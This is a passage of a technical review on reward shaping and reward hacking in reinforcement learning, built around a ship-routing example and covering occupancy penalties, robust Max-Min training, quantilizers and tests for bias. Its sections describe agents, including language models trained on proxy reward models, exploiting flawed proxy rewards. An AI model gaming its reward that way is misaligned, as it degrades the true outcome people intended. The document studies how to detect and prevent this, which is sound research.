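HEPO's minimum can also be too low, as it would be for the ship. If the frequency term is the whole heuristic reward, the heuristic policy will stay in busy water until the voyage is cut off after 100 moves, and its task return will be −60 at best. An agent that takes the 30-move lane has a task return of 10, so it meets the constraint. The multiplier α then falls to zero, and HEPO maximises the plain sum of the rewards, which is 25 for the lane and 20 for the direct route. The direct route would score higher if α were above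 0.5, but α stays at zero while the constraint is met. EIPO would rule out the lane if its second policy had found the direct route, which has a task return of 20.

This case is extreme because a bonus for traffic alone gives no information about where the port is, whereas the heuristic rewards in Lee and colleagues' tests were meant to be enough to solve the task. It does show that under HEPO's constraint, the agent should do no worse than one that follows the heuristic rewards but may still do worse than one that ignores them. Lee and colleagues state that HEPO has no theoretical guarantee of reaching the optimal policy.

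### Constraining the danger itself

All of these methods judge the agent by its task return, which is right for a learning aid. If traffic stands in for safety, a designer can instead try to measure the danger and limit it directly:

maximise J(π), subject to risk of grounding ≤ limit

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the program can penalize risk with a multiplier that rises while the policy is over the risk limit. In the shoal example, the shortcut saves 1 point but adds a 1% risk of grounding, so the ship takes the longer route once the penalty for a grounding passes 100 points. The program finds this penalty by itself, which is useful when a shipping company knows how much risk it will accept but not how many extra moves a grounding is worth.

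The designer needs an estimate of the risk for this, but groundings are too rare to provide one. It is more practical to use the clearance under the keel, which is the charted depth plus the tide, minus the ship's draught. Clearance is still a proxy, but it is much more closely related to the danger than traffic is, and the program can calculate it for every move once it has a chart of depths.

Where the charts are poor, the designer can use past traffic to improve the risk estimate, lowering it along tracks that ships of the same draught have followed safely. Traffic affects the agent's choices only through that estimate, so the agent gains nothing by circling in a lane or by choosing a very busy channel over one that is already safe enough.

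One objection to a limit is that someone has to design it, just as someone had to design the weight. If a limit of one grounding in a thousand voyages applies to the average over all voyages, the agent can take a shortcut that has a 1 in 100 chance of grounding the ship, as long as it does so on no more than one voyage in ten. If the shortcut saves one move and a grounding is as bad as 10,000 extra moves, using it that often saves a tenth of a move per voyage on average and adds expected damage equal to ten moves. Applying the limit to each voyage separately would prevent this. If the damage from a grounding is known, a penalty of 10,000 points per grounding would also prevent it, without a limit.

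Limits can also be too strict. The force limit that Hu and colleagues borrowed required the average force in a robot's joints to stay below 0.25, and they expected that following it would most probably lead to a suboptimal policy. For a ship, the worst case is a limit that no route can meet. If every route into the port carries a risk of two in a thousand and the limit is one in a thousand, the penalty keeps rising as long as the ship keeps sailing there, until the agent scores best by never arriving.

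## When staying close to familiar behaviour protects the objective

Most methods for keeping a bonus subordinate to the task reward assume that the task reward is right. If the task reward is a flawed proxy, following it more faithfully can do more harm, and a pull towards familiar behaviour may prevent some of that harm. MariNav's penalties for fuel and time are flawed in this way because they leave out groundings. This matters little for the voyages captains make, because captains rarely cross shoals and a voyage that saves fuel and time is usually better. The reward becomes misleading when the agent finds a shortcut that no captain would take.

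Designers choose a reward with ordinary behaviour in mind, and they are most likely to notice its mistakes there. An agent that stays close to what captains do also benefits from their unwritten knowledge of things the reward omits. Developers of language models use similar reasoning when they penalise a model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the model near the kind of text its reward model was trained on.

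### A proxy that works for familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this argument into a definition and a theorem. They begin with a *reference policy*, a known way of behaving such as that of human drivers or past captains. A proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if the two rewards have a correlation of r, greater than zero, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces:

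r = average of [(proxy − its mean)/σ_proxy] × [(true − its mean)/σ_true]

Here σ is the standard deviation of each reward, and the averages weight each move by how often the reference policy makes it. Moves it never makes have no weight, so the proxy can be completely wrong about them and still have a correlation of 1.

*Reward hacking* then means that a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This test is much more lenient than requiring that no change of policy could ever raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. An agent that takes a 30-move lane because of a bonus, even though a 20-move route exists, is biased. But if captains take the same lane, the agent isn't reward hacking under this definition, because it does no worse than they do.

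The definition also covers rewards learned from data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's average squared error on familiar behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the two rewards is at least 0.9.

### The guarantee

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much true reward the agent gains over the reference policy:

[J_true(π) − J_true(ref)]/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × {[J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(ref)]/σ_proxy − √[(1 − r²) × χ²]}

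- π is the agent's policy and ref is the reference policy.
- J_true and J_proxy are a policy's average true and proxy reward per move, with later moves discounted.
- σ_true, σ_proxy and r are the standard deviations and the correlation defined above.
- χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how far the agent's occupancy measure is from the reference policy's.

χ² compares two occupancy measures, each scaled to sum to 1. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the squared difference between the two occupancies divided by the reference policy's occupancy.

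Suppose each voyage is a single choice between routes. If 20% of past ships took a certain route and the agent always takes it, χ² is 1/0.2 − 1, or 4. With a correlation of 0.8, the penalty inside the curly brackets is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. If the route's proxy reward is 1.6 standard deviations above average, its true reward must be at least (1.6 − 1.2)/0.8, or 0.5, standard deviations above average. With a correlation of only 0.4, that minimum falls to −0.58, so the route could be worse than the past ships' average.

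The proof separates the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the error is the proxy minus r times the true reward. Its variance over the reference policy's moves is 1 − r². An agent can raise its average error only by making different moves from the reference policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that rise to √[(1 − r²) × χ²]. Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the true reward.

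A designer who can't observe the true reward can therefore train the agent to maximise

J_proxy(π) − λ × √χ², where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²)

The more strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward, the weaker the penalty needs to be. Copying the reference policy gives zero proxy gain and zero penalty, so an agent that perfectly optimises the penalised objective can't end up with a penalty larger than its gain. By the theorem, it then can't do worse than the reference policy on the true reward. This rules out reward hacking but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

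### Penalising actions or visited states

The usual penalty for language models is based on the KL divergence between action probabilities, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty uses a different formula and compares occupancies.

The formulas give very different results for rare behaviour. The table lists both divergences for an agent that always takes one route, according to how many past ships took that route.

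| Past ships on the route | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 6.9 |
| None | infinite | infinite |

The KL penalty rises slowly as a route gets rarer, so a large proxy reward can outweigh it. But the chi-squared penalty rises about tenfold each time the route becomes ten times rarer.

Comparing only actions can also miss changes that build up over time. Suppose past ships had a 1% chance of leaving the lane on each move and the agent has a 5% chance. The difference is only four percentage points per move, but over 20 moves the agent has a 64% chance of leaving the lane, compared with 18% for the past ships. A penalty on occupancy depends on where the ship ends up. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty on action probabilities alone can fail. For every correlation below 1, they construct a task in which the agent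 improves its penalised score and still does worse than the reference policy.

Occupancy is harder to penalise because nobody can calculate it directly in a large task. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) instead trains a second network to classify whether a move came from the agent or the reference policy. The penalty increases with the network's estimated probability that the move came from the agent.

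### Results with a fixed proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in the motorway on-ramp simulation and three other realistic tasks:

- **Pandemic:** the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- **Blood glucose:** the agent chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient, and the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of health.
- **Language model:** a reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

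The reference policies imitate a standard model of human driving, real and hand-written pandemic strategies, and an existing insulin controller. The language model's reference is its version before reinforcement learning. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
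|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
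| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its reference policy. Penalising actions prevented this but gave essentially no improvement on the pandemic and glucose tasks. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time can stay close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Penalising states and actions together did better on all three tasks where the researchers compared the two approaches. Penalising states alone was less reliable, and on the traffic task it was no better than penalising actions.

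The language model receives one prompt and gives one answer, which doesn't affect the next prompt. The two kinds of penalty are therefore the same, so there are no separate results for occupancy. Chi-squared was also more consistent than KL for the language model. In one of the five KL runs, a judging model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 12% of the time, compared with 52% in the worst chi-squared run.

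These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A designer who needs a proxy can't choose the weight that way. In the traffic task, halving the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions made results vary widely between runs, and halving it again brought back the collapse. On the glucose task, the strongest penalty gave a true reward of −113.3, well below the reference policy, even though too strong a penalty should be safe in theory. An agent that optimised the penalised reward exactly could have copied the reference policy, so the estimated divergence or the training itself must have gone wrong.

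### Preparing for the worst possible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. They consider every true reward that would have the assumed correlation with the proxy, find the one under which the agent does worst, and train the agent to do as well as possible under it. If G is the agent's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, its true gain in the worst case is

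r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

The new formula gives the exact worst case, whereas the old one gave a lower limit. For the route that 20% of ships took, with a correlation of 0.8, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5 to 0.56 standard deviations. However, both formulas become positive when G exceeds √[(1 − r²) × χ²], so the new one can guarantee a larger improvement only for policies that the old one could already show to be better than the reference.

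Liu and colleagues compared their Max-Min method with ORPO on the same four tasks and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. They rescaled the rewards so that the reference policy scores 0.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
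| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Max-Min had a better worst case on every task but a lower true reward on three of the five. Preparing for the worst reward consistent with the proxy can lower the true reward. On the pandemic task, ORPO fell below the reference policy, although it had beaten that policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments.

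All of the worst cases are negative, so an agent that copied the reference policy would have had a better worst case. The worst cases also leave out episodes in which the agent did something the reference policy never did. Part of ORPO's difficulty was that its second network had too little training to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. Training that network longer roughly halved how often the traffic agent made moves that the reference policy never made, and the Max-Min agent made none.

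A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did better, with worst cases of 0.20 on traffic and 0.65 on the pandemic. The agent should therefore beat the reference policy under any reward of that kind with the assumed correlation. When Liu and colleagues allowed the true reward to include features missing from the proxy, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. This protection is weakest when the designer has left something out, as with groundings.

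The assumed correlation, r, matters a great deal in practice. Liu and colleagues trained Max-Min with nine values of r on each of the four tasks other than the language model. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the agent earned less true reward than the reference policy. Many of these failures were at low values of r, where the penalty should be strongest, so they probably reflect the difficulty of estimating the penalty. For the main results, Liu and colleagues chose r largely by looking at worst-case scores, which doesn't require the true reward. The agents trained with those values beat the reference policy on all four tasks.

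### The better route that nobody has taken

The theorem applies only if the agent sticks to moves that the reference policy sometimes makes, so it does not cover a route that no ship has taken, however short and safe. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge this, and also prove that some improvements cannot be guaranteed even within familiar behaviour. The pandemic results suggest that caution can prevent much of the possible improvement. The best penalised agent in that task achieved only about 21% of the improvement from training on the true reward, compared with 84% for traffic and 86% for glucose.

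KL penalties have a similar limit. When each voyage is one choice between routes, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the best policy under such a penalty as

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a direct route is 10 points better than the lane and β is 2. If 10% of past ships took the direct route, the agent takes it 94% of the time. If one ship in a thousand did, the agent takes it 13% of the time, and if none did, it never does.

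Weak demonstrations cause the same problem even when they include the best action. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded actions and are penalised for departing from them. It proves that a constant penalty keeps the agent from reaching the best policy if the recorded actions aren't the best ones. In a simple test, the best action was at (0, 0) and the recorded actions were centred on (2, 2). Every standard form of the penalty led the agent to a compromise between the two.

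The paper's remedy is to replace a recorded action with one from a slowly updated copy of the agent's own policy when that looks like a better direction to move in. On a hopping robot, this raised one standard method's score from 98.0 to 111.6. The change helped in most comparisons but lowered the score in a few. Removing the penalty isn't a good alternative, because the agent's estimates of how good its actions are become less reliable as it moves away from the data.

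Updating the reference policy doesn't fully solve the problem either. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a language model trained with a KL penalty for moving away from the best version found so far. With a moderate penalty, the model improved briefly and then became unstable. A penalty ten times as strong discouraged all changes, including useful ones.

Another option is to relax the penalty during training. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) keeps a driving agent close to a simple rule-based controller at first, then loosens the penalty so that the agent can surpass it. This makes sense if the controller is only a learning aid and the reward is sound. But if the penalty is meant to guard against a flawed reward, relaxing it gives the agent more freedom to exploit the flaw.

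A *quantilizer* limits optimisation differently. It ranks the options by the proxy and chooses at random from the top share, such as the best 10% of past voyages. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced this idea, by its researcher Jessica Taylor, as a safer alternative to maximising a score that omits something important. A 10% quantilizer takes no route more than ten times as often as past ships did. If past ships ran aground on one voyage in 10,000, the quantilizer will run aground on at most one in 1,000, provided conditions haven't changed. But it can't choose a route that nobody has taken, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy set of past choices would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that optimising less hard in general would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety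 measure.

### How the penalty differs from a frequency bonus

A frequency bonus and an occupancy penalty both favour familiar behaviour, but the best policy under each can differ. If 90% of past ships took the lane, the frequency bonus is highest for an agent that always takes it. The occupancy penalty is zero only for an agent that takes the other route 10% of the time, though it is small for an agent that always takes the lane (χ² = 0.11).

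The difference is larger when a ship loiters. The bonus for each move is the same however often the ship has been there, but the penalty depends on the agent's whole pattern of visits. Suppose past ships spread their time evenly over the lane's 30 cells and the agent spreads its time evenly over only six of them. It visits each of the six five times as often as past ships did, and χ² rises to 4. The penalty therefore discourages a ship from circling in popular water, while an uncapped bonus can encourage it.

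The bonus is more lenient towards an unused route than an exact occupancy penalty, which would be infinite. If the bonus is small enough, the agent will still take an unused route that is much shorter.

The penalty's weight is also easier to justify than a bonus of 0.5, which has no such basis, because the weight follows from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. For ships, that correlation is hard to estimate. Suppose the proxy's standard deviation across past voyages is 5 points, and one voyage in 100 passed a shoal with a 1% risk of running aground, which would be as bad as 10,000 extra moves. If those voyages were otherwise ordinary, the correlation is only about 0.45, so the penalty has to be strong.

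If past captains always avoided the shoal, the correlation across their voyages would be 1, because the proxy would be wrong only about a route they never took. The formula would then set the penalty's weight to zero. The only protection left would be the theorem's condition that the agent make only moves the reference policy made. MariNav's action mask would enforce a version of that condition if its graph contains only edges that ships have used, but it would rule out both the shoal and any safe shortcuts that ships haven't tried.

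## Tests that show whether a shaping term has biased the agent

An agent's training score, which is the sum of its task reward and its shaping bonus, can rise while the agent gets worse at its task. If the ship-routing agent switches from the 20-move direct route to the 30-move lane, a bonus of 0.5 per move in the lane raises its score from 20 to 25 while its task return falls from 20 to 10. The score would also rise if the agent found a shorter route, so a rising score alone doesn't show whether the agent has improved.

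### Scoring the agent on the task reward alone

The easiest test needs no further training. The designer runs the trained agent on a set of voyages, records each reward term separately and leaves the bonus out of the total. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true and shaped returns separately. They closely examined eight driving papers that used shaping, and only three reported any return. Most compared agents by other measures, such as collisions, which makes it hard to tell whether bad driving came from the reward or from imperfect learning.

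Bahrpeyma recommends scoring the agent on the task reward throughout training, not just at the end. In the example, the task return would reach 20 and then drop to 10 while the training score kept rising, which is good evidence that the agent is giving up task return for a higher training score. A final task return of 10 is harder to interpret on its own, because the agent may have learned badly or there may be no better route. The designer should also report how many voyages reach port, because an average over completed voyages overstates the performance of an agent that completes only the easy ones.

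### Retraining without the term

The next test is to train a new agent with the frequency term set to zero and everything else unchanged. MariNav's published comparison can't serve as this test because it also removed the progress term.

The Arctic study by Vaidheeswaran and colleagues shows why it matters to change one thing at a time. Hidden vessel profiles made a neural network's predictions worse, but they would have looked useful in the comparison researchers usually make, between a network with such profiles and a simple weighted sum.

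Removing the bonus and nothing else still changes both which route is best and how easy it is to learn. Suppose the agent trained without the bonus never learns to steer well and takes 36 moves. Its task return is 4, compared with 10 for the agent trained with the bonus. The bonus helped, but it still favours the lane over the direct route.

An improvement after removing the bonus is also ambiguous, since the bonus may have changed the best route or just made training less stable. Two more versions of the reward help distinguish these explanations. One gives every move the same bonus, equal to the original average, which shows how much of the effect comes from raising the reward for all moves. The other assigns the existing bonuses to edges at random. Bahrpeyma recommends testing a deliberately misleading signal like this, and tuning each version a comparable amount. If the designers chose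 the learning rate with the bonus on, an agent trained without it starts at a disadvantage.

### Varying the weight

Training the agent at several bonus weights shows how much task return it gives up as the bonus grows. The table adds two made-up routes to the example. As before, the task return includes only the progress and base terms, with no discounting.

| Route | Moves | Moves in busy water | Task return | Bonus per busy move at which it scores highest |
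|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 | 0 | 20 | below 0.27 |
| Partly in the lane | 24 | 15 | 16 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Mostly in the lane | 27 | 20 | 13 | never |
| Lane | 30 | 30 | 10 | above 0.40 |

The designer plots each agent's task return against the number of busy moves it makes. If agents optimised perfectly, raising the bonus's weight could never increase the task return or reduce the number of busy moves. So if the task return goes up when the weight rises from zero to a small value, the bonus is probably helping the agent learn. If the task return falls and busy moves increase, the agent is trading task return for busy moves. If both fall, training has probably broken down.

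Routes can exist where the plot has a gap. The 27-move route, for example, is a reasonable compromise, but no weight makes it the best. The weight also has to multiply the bonus after MariNav's cap is applied, or the cap will remove most of the change. With a capped bonus of 0.5, a weight above 2 can let the agent gain reward by circling.

### Comparing the agent with an exact planner

MariNav's graph has 8,687 cells, which is small enough for a planner to find the best route exactly. This takes more programming than retraining but much less computing. With fixed winds and no discounting, every move still has a net penalty of at least 0.5 after the bonus, so Dijkstra's algorithm works. The progress term adds the same total to every completed route, so the planner can ignore it.

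The designer runs the planner once with the bonus and once without it, then scores both routes on the task reward. The agent's shortfall from the task optimum splits into two parts:

bias = task return of the best route without the bonus − task return of the best route with it

learning error = task return of the best route for the reward used in training − task return of the agent

For an agent trained without the bonus, the bias is zero.

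| Agent | Task return | Bias | Learning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the bonus, takes the lane | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Trained without the bonus, takes 36 moves | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Trained with the bonus, takes the direct route | 20 | 10 | −10 |

The first two rows explain the misleading result of the removal test. The agent without the bonus did worse only because it learned badly. In the third row, the agent does well on the task because it hasn't found the route its reward favours. A designer who tested only the agent would miss the bias, and further training could make the agent worse.

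Unlike MariNav's published planners, this planner must be able to choose from the same speeds as the agent and must have no traffic penalty of its own. If the agent was trained with discounting, both planner runs should use the agent's discount factor and include the progress term. Otherwise the designer may blame the bonus for a detour that discounting caused.

The planner also has the day's winds for every location, whereas the agent receives only the local wind direction. MariNav's winds come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather from observations and models. *BERS* (2026), which describes a method for routing ships around bad weather, warns that such data are hindsight, not a forecast. The agent may therefore do worse than the planner because it has less information, and the calculation above would count this gap as learning error. This affects the bias estimate less because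 both planner runs use the same wind data.

### Planting a better route

A biased reward will look harmless if the shortest route is also the busiest on every test voyage. To test for bias, the designer can edit the traffic record for one voyage so that each edge of a short route has a single crossing and each edge of a longer route has thousands. The designer then trains an agent on the edited graph and checks which route it takes.

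Repeating this test with busy routes that are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% longer than the short route measures the agent's detour ratio. If the edge weight is a count and the only penalties are the base penalty and fuel at 14 knots, a perfect agent without discounting should accept a busy route up to about 57% longer, so it should take the busy route in the first four cases and the short route in the last.

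An agent may also miss the short route because it never explored that route. Training a second agent on the same graph without the bonus helps check this. If the second agent finds the short route and the first doesn't, the bonus is the likely cause.

The designer has to edit the graph before training, because MariNav's agent doesn't observe edge weights and wouldn't detect a later change. The short route also can't begin with the least-used exit from a cell with six neighbours, because the action mask blocks that exit on the first move.

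### Asking people to rank routes before training

Only someone who knows the dangers can judge whether a bonus that stands in for safety is worth the task return lost to it; these tests can't show that. Before training anything, designers can ask such people to compare example routes, then check whether the reward ranks the routes the same way.

Knox and colleagues used this check to find driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked. A single disagreement reveals a flaw, but it shows how serious the flaw is only if people strongly prefer one of the two. Knox and colleagues also suggest taking a recorded trip with undesirable behaviour and changing it just enough to remove that behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. For a ship, the designer could straighten a detour that a mariner considers pointless and compare the two returns.

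Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

coefficient = (P − Q)/√[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

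In one of their examples, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The reward ranks the other five pairs correctly, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. One weakness of the measure is that every pair counts equally, so accepting a 10% chance of a crash lowers the coefficient no more than a trivial mistake would.

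Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the options in each pair have the same starting conditions. Converting a traffic bonus to a potential would therefore remove its effect on the coefficient. The coefficient can't show whether either version is easy to learn from.

Eleven people experienced in reinforcement learning tried the measure on a small grid world task, in which an agent has to eat but can't do so while thirsty. They saw a ranking of 12 example episodes and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% with an added chart of the rankings. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale when they had the coefficients. The ranking came from the task's own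 score, so the study shows how the measure can perform with an ideal expert.

In a follow-up, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns for 15 pairs of video clips and which clip an expert preferred. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had also seen the coefficient, and 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. Setting the weights was still slow, with an average of 44 adjustments even with the coefficient, so the researchers also developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can use to learn a reward directly from people's choices.

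It is less clear how many comparisons a designer needs. In the grid world, coefficients from 12 episodes agreed closely with those from 1,200, but the task was simple and 12 ranked episodes give 66 pairs. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used a version of the coefficient to filter reward functions for a racing game. It took about 100 comparisons for the coefficient to predict comfortably better than chance which trained agents their AI judge would prefer. People familiar with the game agreed with one another only about 79% of the time, so mariners may well disagree about routes too.

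If every example is an ordinary voyage, the check can't reveal a reward that favours circling. The designer should also include the planner's best routes with and without the bonus, and some deliberately bad routes.

The examples can be imagined voyages. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method for learning reward weights from choices between imagined outcomes that differ in at most two respects. A mariner could choose between a voyage that takes two hours longer and one with ten more kilometres in poorly charted water. Repeated choices like this would give a weight for safety that doesn't depend on traffic. On pandemic, insulin and driving tasks, the method produced reward functions closer to the intended ones than those a language model wrote directly. The choices in these tests came from a known reward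 function or a language model, so the method still needs testing with people.

### The missing ship-routing experiment

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues say that MariNav's frequency term doesn't dominate the reward, but they don't test this. A test would need a definition of "dominate". One reasonable standard is that the term doesn't dominate if it adds no more than 2% to average fuel use and sailing time. Researchers should publish their standard before they start the test.

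Developers should also check in the code whether the edge weight is a probability or a count. Before training an agent, they can then run the planner with and without the bonus for 1,000 random pairs of ports, on days from every season, to see how often the bonus changes the best route.

Next, the researchers would train agents under five conditions, with the action mask and all other reward terms unchanged.

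| Frequency term | What it tests |
|---|---|
| As published | The agent in question |
| Removed | The total effect of the term |
| Same average bonus for every move | The effect of making all moves cheaper |
| Same bonuses on random edges | The effect of misleading traffic data |
| Traffic score used as a potential | Whether traffic can help learning without changing the best route |

Each condition needs about 20 random seeds. MariNav's best agent had a standard deviation of 2.45 points over three seeds. If that is typical, a comparison with three seeds per condition has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7.5 points, while one with 20 seeds has the same chance of detecting about 2.2. The full test would take 100 training runs, compared with 27 in the original study. Retraining the first two conditions on a graph that includes all navigable water would add 40 runs and show whether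 the mask hides the effect of the bonus.

The agents would train on 50 pairs of ports and be tested on 100 other pairs. Half of the test pairs would be chosen at random, to measure the typical effect. The other half would be the pairs where the bonus changes the planner's route most, and the researchers should report the results for these separately.

The main measures would be fuel, sailing time, the number of moves in winds above 10 m/s, and the share of voyages that reach port. The researchers should also record how many of each ship's moves follow the busiest tenth of edges. This overlap helps explain a detour but shouldn't count as success, because the bonus rewards it directly. If the term is meant to make voyages safer, they also need a depth chart to measure clearance under the keel. Without one, the experiment can show how much fuel and time the preference adds, but not whether it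 makes voyages safer.

The claim would hold if both the planner and the trained agents stayed within the 2% limit. The whole 95% confidence interval for the added fuel and time should lie below 2%. A non-significant difference between agents isn't enough, because a small or noisy experiment would easily produce one.

The claim would fail if the bonus pushed the planner's routes over the limit and the trained agents made the same detours. If only the planner exceeded the limit, the reward would still be biased, and the agents might learn the same detours with longer training. If only the agents exceeded it, the bonus would be making the task harder to learn, but it would not be making routes that are much worse optimal.

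The agents might also do better with the bonus even though it makes the planner's routes worse. In that case the term both helps learning and introduces bias, and testing the potential-based version would show whether designers can keep the learning benefit while avoiding the detours.
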